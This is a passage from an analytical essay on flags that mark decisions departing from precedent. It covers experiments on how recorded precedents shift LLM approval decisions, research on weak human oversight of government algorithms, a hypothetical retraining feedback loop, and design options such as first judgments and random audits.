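The most detailed evidence on language models and precedent comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases, then varied the cases' recorded decisions separately from their facts. Their main experiment used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine real policies, such as Apple's warranty and Airbnb's refund rules. Each request was a close call that the model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The past cases matched the request except for a few details, changed so that the policy clearly supported one answer.

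The table shows how often the model approved the new request. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past facts supported approval | Past facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 42 points on average, even though the request and the policy stayed the same. The effect was also large in two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It was much smaller when the past cases were near-copies of a different request, and it was small when the request was not a close call. The threshold model likewise predicts that pressure on people mainly affects close calls.

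The facts had the opposite effect. When the model saw past cases that clearly deserved approval, it approved the new request less often, perhaps because the request looked weak beside them. For example, a customer who has played a game for three hours looks less deserving next to three customers who played for under two hours. Yao and colleagues found that the drop was about as large for requests that human reviewers would have approved as for those they would have denied, so the model was not simply correcting mistaken approvals.

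Even correctly recorded precedents made the model stricter. It approved 55.1% of requests without precedents, 44.1% when it was shown correct approvals, and 28.7% when it was shown correct denials. A second model checking the decision against the same precedents might find nothing unusual, because those precedents had already shaped the decision.

Errors in the records spread in the same way. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the stored decisions, which moved DeepSeek's new decisions 18 points toward the errors. Reversing the cases most likely to come up in a search moved them 40 points. Having a model decide each past case afresh before showing it removed most of this shift, but the checking model also made mistakes. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counted those mistakes, the improvement was 31 to 50%, short of their 70% goal.

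When the model decided the same close call twice with the same correctly recorded precedents, its two decisions differed 14.7% of the time. A deviation flag on such a model will therefore sometimes pick up random variation, and having the model decide again is an easy way to check for this.

Precedents can also improve accuracy. On 24 cases that a simple calculation could settle, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents and 93.8% with three correct ones. When the decisions recorded in the precedents were reversed, it was right 81.2% of the time. With so few cases, the difference between the results for correct and reversed precedents could be due to chance.

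Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found that the benefit of precedents depends heavily on the model. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read text but return only a choice or a probability. When Jev was given five similar past cases as well as Facebook's hate-speech rules, it chose the right rule or correctly found no violation 51.6% of the time, up from 29.4%. On a broad set of Reddit communities, adding past cases raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6%, barely better than the 50% it would have scored by always answering that no rule had been broken. Laya gained much less on both tests, and on a set of tweets, precedents cut its accuracy at spotting offensive language from 74.5% to 52.9%.

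Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past inconsistency or bias. They also tested an alternative, sending cases to human review when the model is least confident. On posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev was highly confident about 72% of its decisions, and 94% of those were right, compared with 87% overall. Unlike a deviation flag, this method doesn't single out a decision for being unusual, but it will miss errors the model makes confidently.

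### Why human oversight often fails

In all three arrangements a person makes the final decision, and many governments treat this as the main safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that staff be able to override the algorithm. The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which staff understand the tool and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

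Green, who also co-wrote the experiment on how risk scores change decision rules, found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. A token human presence is enough to satisfy the weakest rules. People who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase their trust in bad advice, and training does not remove automation bias. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and shifting blame from the leaders who adopted the algorithms to frontline staff.

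One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change a sentence, and raises the problems that worried the court if it does.

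Some official guidance also warns that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as fully automated. Like flagging overrides, this approach tracks agreement without considering whether the reviewer was right. Flagging overrides may discourage reviewers from looking for errors, while this warning may lead a reviewer who has correctly agreed with an AI 99 times to start looking for something to overrule.

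Green proposes instead that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. For a deviation flag, an agency would first have to test whether reviewers can tell justified deviations from mistakes.

Later evidence suggests that Green's view of human judgment was too pessimistic for some workplaces. Staff in the child-protection trial and at the Chinese lender added something useful to the tool's output, but most of the bail judges, who had less chance to learn about each case, did worse than their algorithm. This difference supports Green's demand for evidence from the particular workplace, because success or failure in one may not hold in another.

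Other responses try to improve the reviewer's working conditions. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls for stable, healthy and fair working conditions. The EDPS also rejects the assumptions that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. Green has since said that overseers have many cases to review and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

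AI agents make the reviewer's job harder because a small mistake can spread quickly across many systems. Data & Society (2026) concluded from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that users need to set limits before an agent starts, watch it while it runs and check its work afterwards, and that none of these is enough alone. A deviation flag could help users watch the agent and check its work, but in research an unusual step may be what the work requires.

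*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that this debate focuses too much on the person operating the AI and too little on the person whose life it affects. This suggests that deviation flags could also be shown to applicants. Someone refused a benefit that similar applicants usually get has a strong reason to want to know, and could use the information in an appeal. Telling applicants would bring more of these refusals to light, but it would also put more pressure on the official to make the usual decision.

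### The retraining loop

The pressure can compound if an organization trains its next model on decisions that flags have already influenced. In a hypothetical example, an AI model departs from precedent in 10% of its decisions, a tool flags all of these, and reviewers reverse 30% of them. A new model trained on the results departs from precedent in 7% of cases. If reviewers keep reversing 30% of the deviations, the next two models deviate in 4.9% and 3.4% of cases.

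Reviewers in this example reverse good and bad deviations equally often, so their rulings don't show which deviations were good. The table shows how errors change in two versions of the example. Both versions assume that every decision that originally followed precedent was correct.

| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that deviate | 10% | 7% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
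| Errors if 40% of the original deviations were justified | 6% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Errors if 60% were justified | 4% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The agency sees only the first row, so it can't tell whether its decisions are getting better or worse. The precedent looks firmer because the usual decision has gone from 90% of the record to almost 97%, and a deviation's anomaly score rises by the same amount. A reviewer who sees the higher score may be more willing to reverse the next deviation, which would speed up the loop.

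Reviewers who are better at telling justified deviations from unjustified ones slow the loss of justified deviations but don't stop it. If four in ten deviations are justified, and reviewers reverse 15% of those and 40% of the unjustified ones, they still reverse 30% overall in the first round. By the fourth model, errors have fallen from 6% to about 2.8%. But if the model can't distinguish justified from unjustified deviations using the data, the justified ones keep disappearing too, falling from 4% of all decisions to less than 0.2% after 20 rounds.

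The loop is weaker when people make the first decision. If staff begin each year with the same views and would deviate in 10% of cases, flags that deter 30% of those deviations will hold the rate at 7% every year. The rate falls further only if the effect builds from year to year, such as when new staff learn from the altered records or the flags become more forceful.

In AI systems that look up past cases, the feedback loop doesn't need retraining, because a new decision can become a precedent as soon as it enters the database. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, describes some that store lessons from earlier evaluations for later ones. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that using models to evaluate the safety of other models could create new feedback loops. Herding can also be worse with these systems than with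 people, because a single model may repeat the same mistake in every case.

In principle, an agency can break the loop by choosing training data independently of the decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that retraining then creates no feedback loop in the model. For example, the agency could have experts judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the flag. But *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that cleaning the data can't restore the independence of people whose behaviour AI has already shaped. Experts who have worked with the flags for years may bring the same habits to the sample.

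The experiments by Yao and colleagues support one link in this chain, since they show that new decisions shift towards recorded ones. They don't measure what happens over several rounds.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

Several changes could reduce the pressure to conform without removing the flag. The evidence for all of them is indirect, because none of the studies described so far tested these changes with a flag computed from past decisions.

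| Design choice | Nearest evidence | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Record a first judgment before the flag | Mock jurors and the radiologist | Whether professionals keep more good deviations |
| Show precedents on both sides | AI models that saw one-sided precedents | Any effect on people |
| Ask for reasons for conforming too | Rules that ask only deviators for reasons | Equal treatment of both choices |
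| Keep flags out of staff appraisal | Bail judges near elections, immigration officers | Removing flags from appraisal |
| Audit conforming decisions at random | Theory of feedback loops | The effect on decisions |
| Track the outcomes of deviations | Bail judges and loan officers | Use with a deviation flag |

Recording a first judgment has the best support, because mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had reviewed the scan twice. First judgments could also supply training data that the flag has influenced less, though people who expect a flag may already have chosen the usual decision to avoid being flagged. An agency can easily get a first judgment from an AI model by running it once without precedents and again with them. If the two answers differ, a person can look at what the precedents changed.

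The argument for showing precedents on both sides rests mostly on the large swings that Yao and colleagues found when all three past cases had the same outcome. But a balanced display can also mislead. If officials refused 95 of 100 similar claims, showing one refusal and one approval makes approval look as common as refusal, so the screen should also give the totals. Two examples may also be too few, since Chen and Zhang found that results were less reliable when people or models had only one to three past cases.

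In the threshold model, asking people to explain every decision, not just deviations, would remove the extra effort of deviating. The antibiotic trial did not test this, because only doctors who prescribed an antibiotic had to give a reason. It would also create much more work for staff, who would have to write 1,000 explanations instead of 50 if 50 of 1,000 decisions deviate. The agency could ask for reasons for all 50 deviations and a random 50 of the conforming decisions, but someone who conformed would then have only about a 5% chance of having to explain, so most of the pressure to conform would remain.

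Keeping flags out of staff appraisals should reduce blame, and the bail and immigration studies show how much scrutiny from voters or supervisors can matter. But scrutiny sometimes helps. Medicare's letters, for example, mainly reduced the less justified prescriptions of quetiapine. An agency that never looks at who deviates may also miss a careless or biased official. It could instead judge staff on how well their decisions turn out and use individual flags only to reconsider cases. For an AI model, the equivalent is to leave flags out of the training reward.

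Random audits of conforming decisions find fewer errors per case than reviews of flagged ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 decisions follow precedent and 2% of these are wrong. Auditing 100 of them would turn up about two errors, whereas 30 of the 50 deviations in the earlier example were wrong. But reviewing the deviations cannot reveal the 19 errors among the conforming decisions. The audit gives only a rough estimate of how many there are, because two errors in 100 are consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 67 among the 950. Audits should also make conforming a less reliable way to avoid scrutiny, but only if the auditors judge the case itself. An auditor who treats agreement with precedent as proof of quality will approve the errors too.

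European banks whose staff override credit models are already legally required to track the outcomes of those overrides. This tracking can identify overrides that improve on the model, but it works less well for grading individuals. If an official deviates 20 times in a year and is right 12 times, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Combining similar deviations across staff gives a more precise estimate, but the selective labels problem remains.

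A more basic change is to stop using deviation as the trigger for an alert. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) proposes making a recommendation only in the kinds of case where people working without help are wrong so often that suggesting the opposite can only improve the result. A doctor who leaves out a common drug would then see an alert only if such omissions had usually been mistakes. To use this rule, a hospital needs a record of which decisions were wrong, collected while doctors were working without the alerts.
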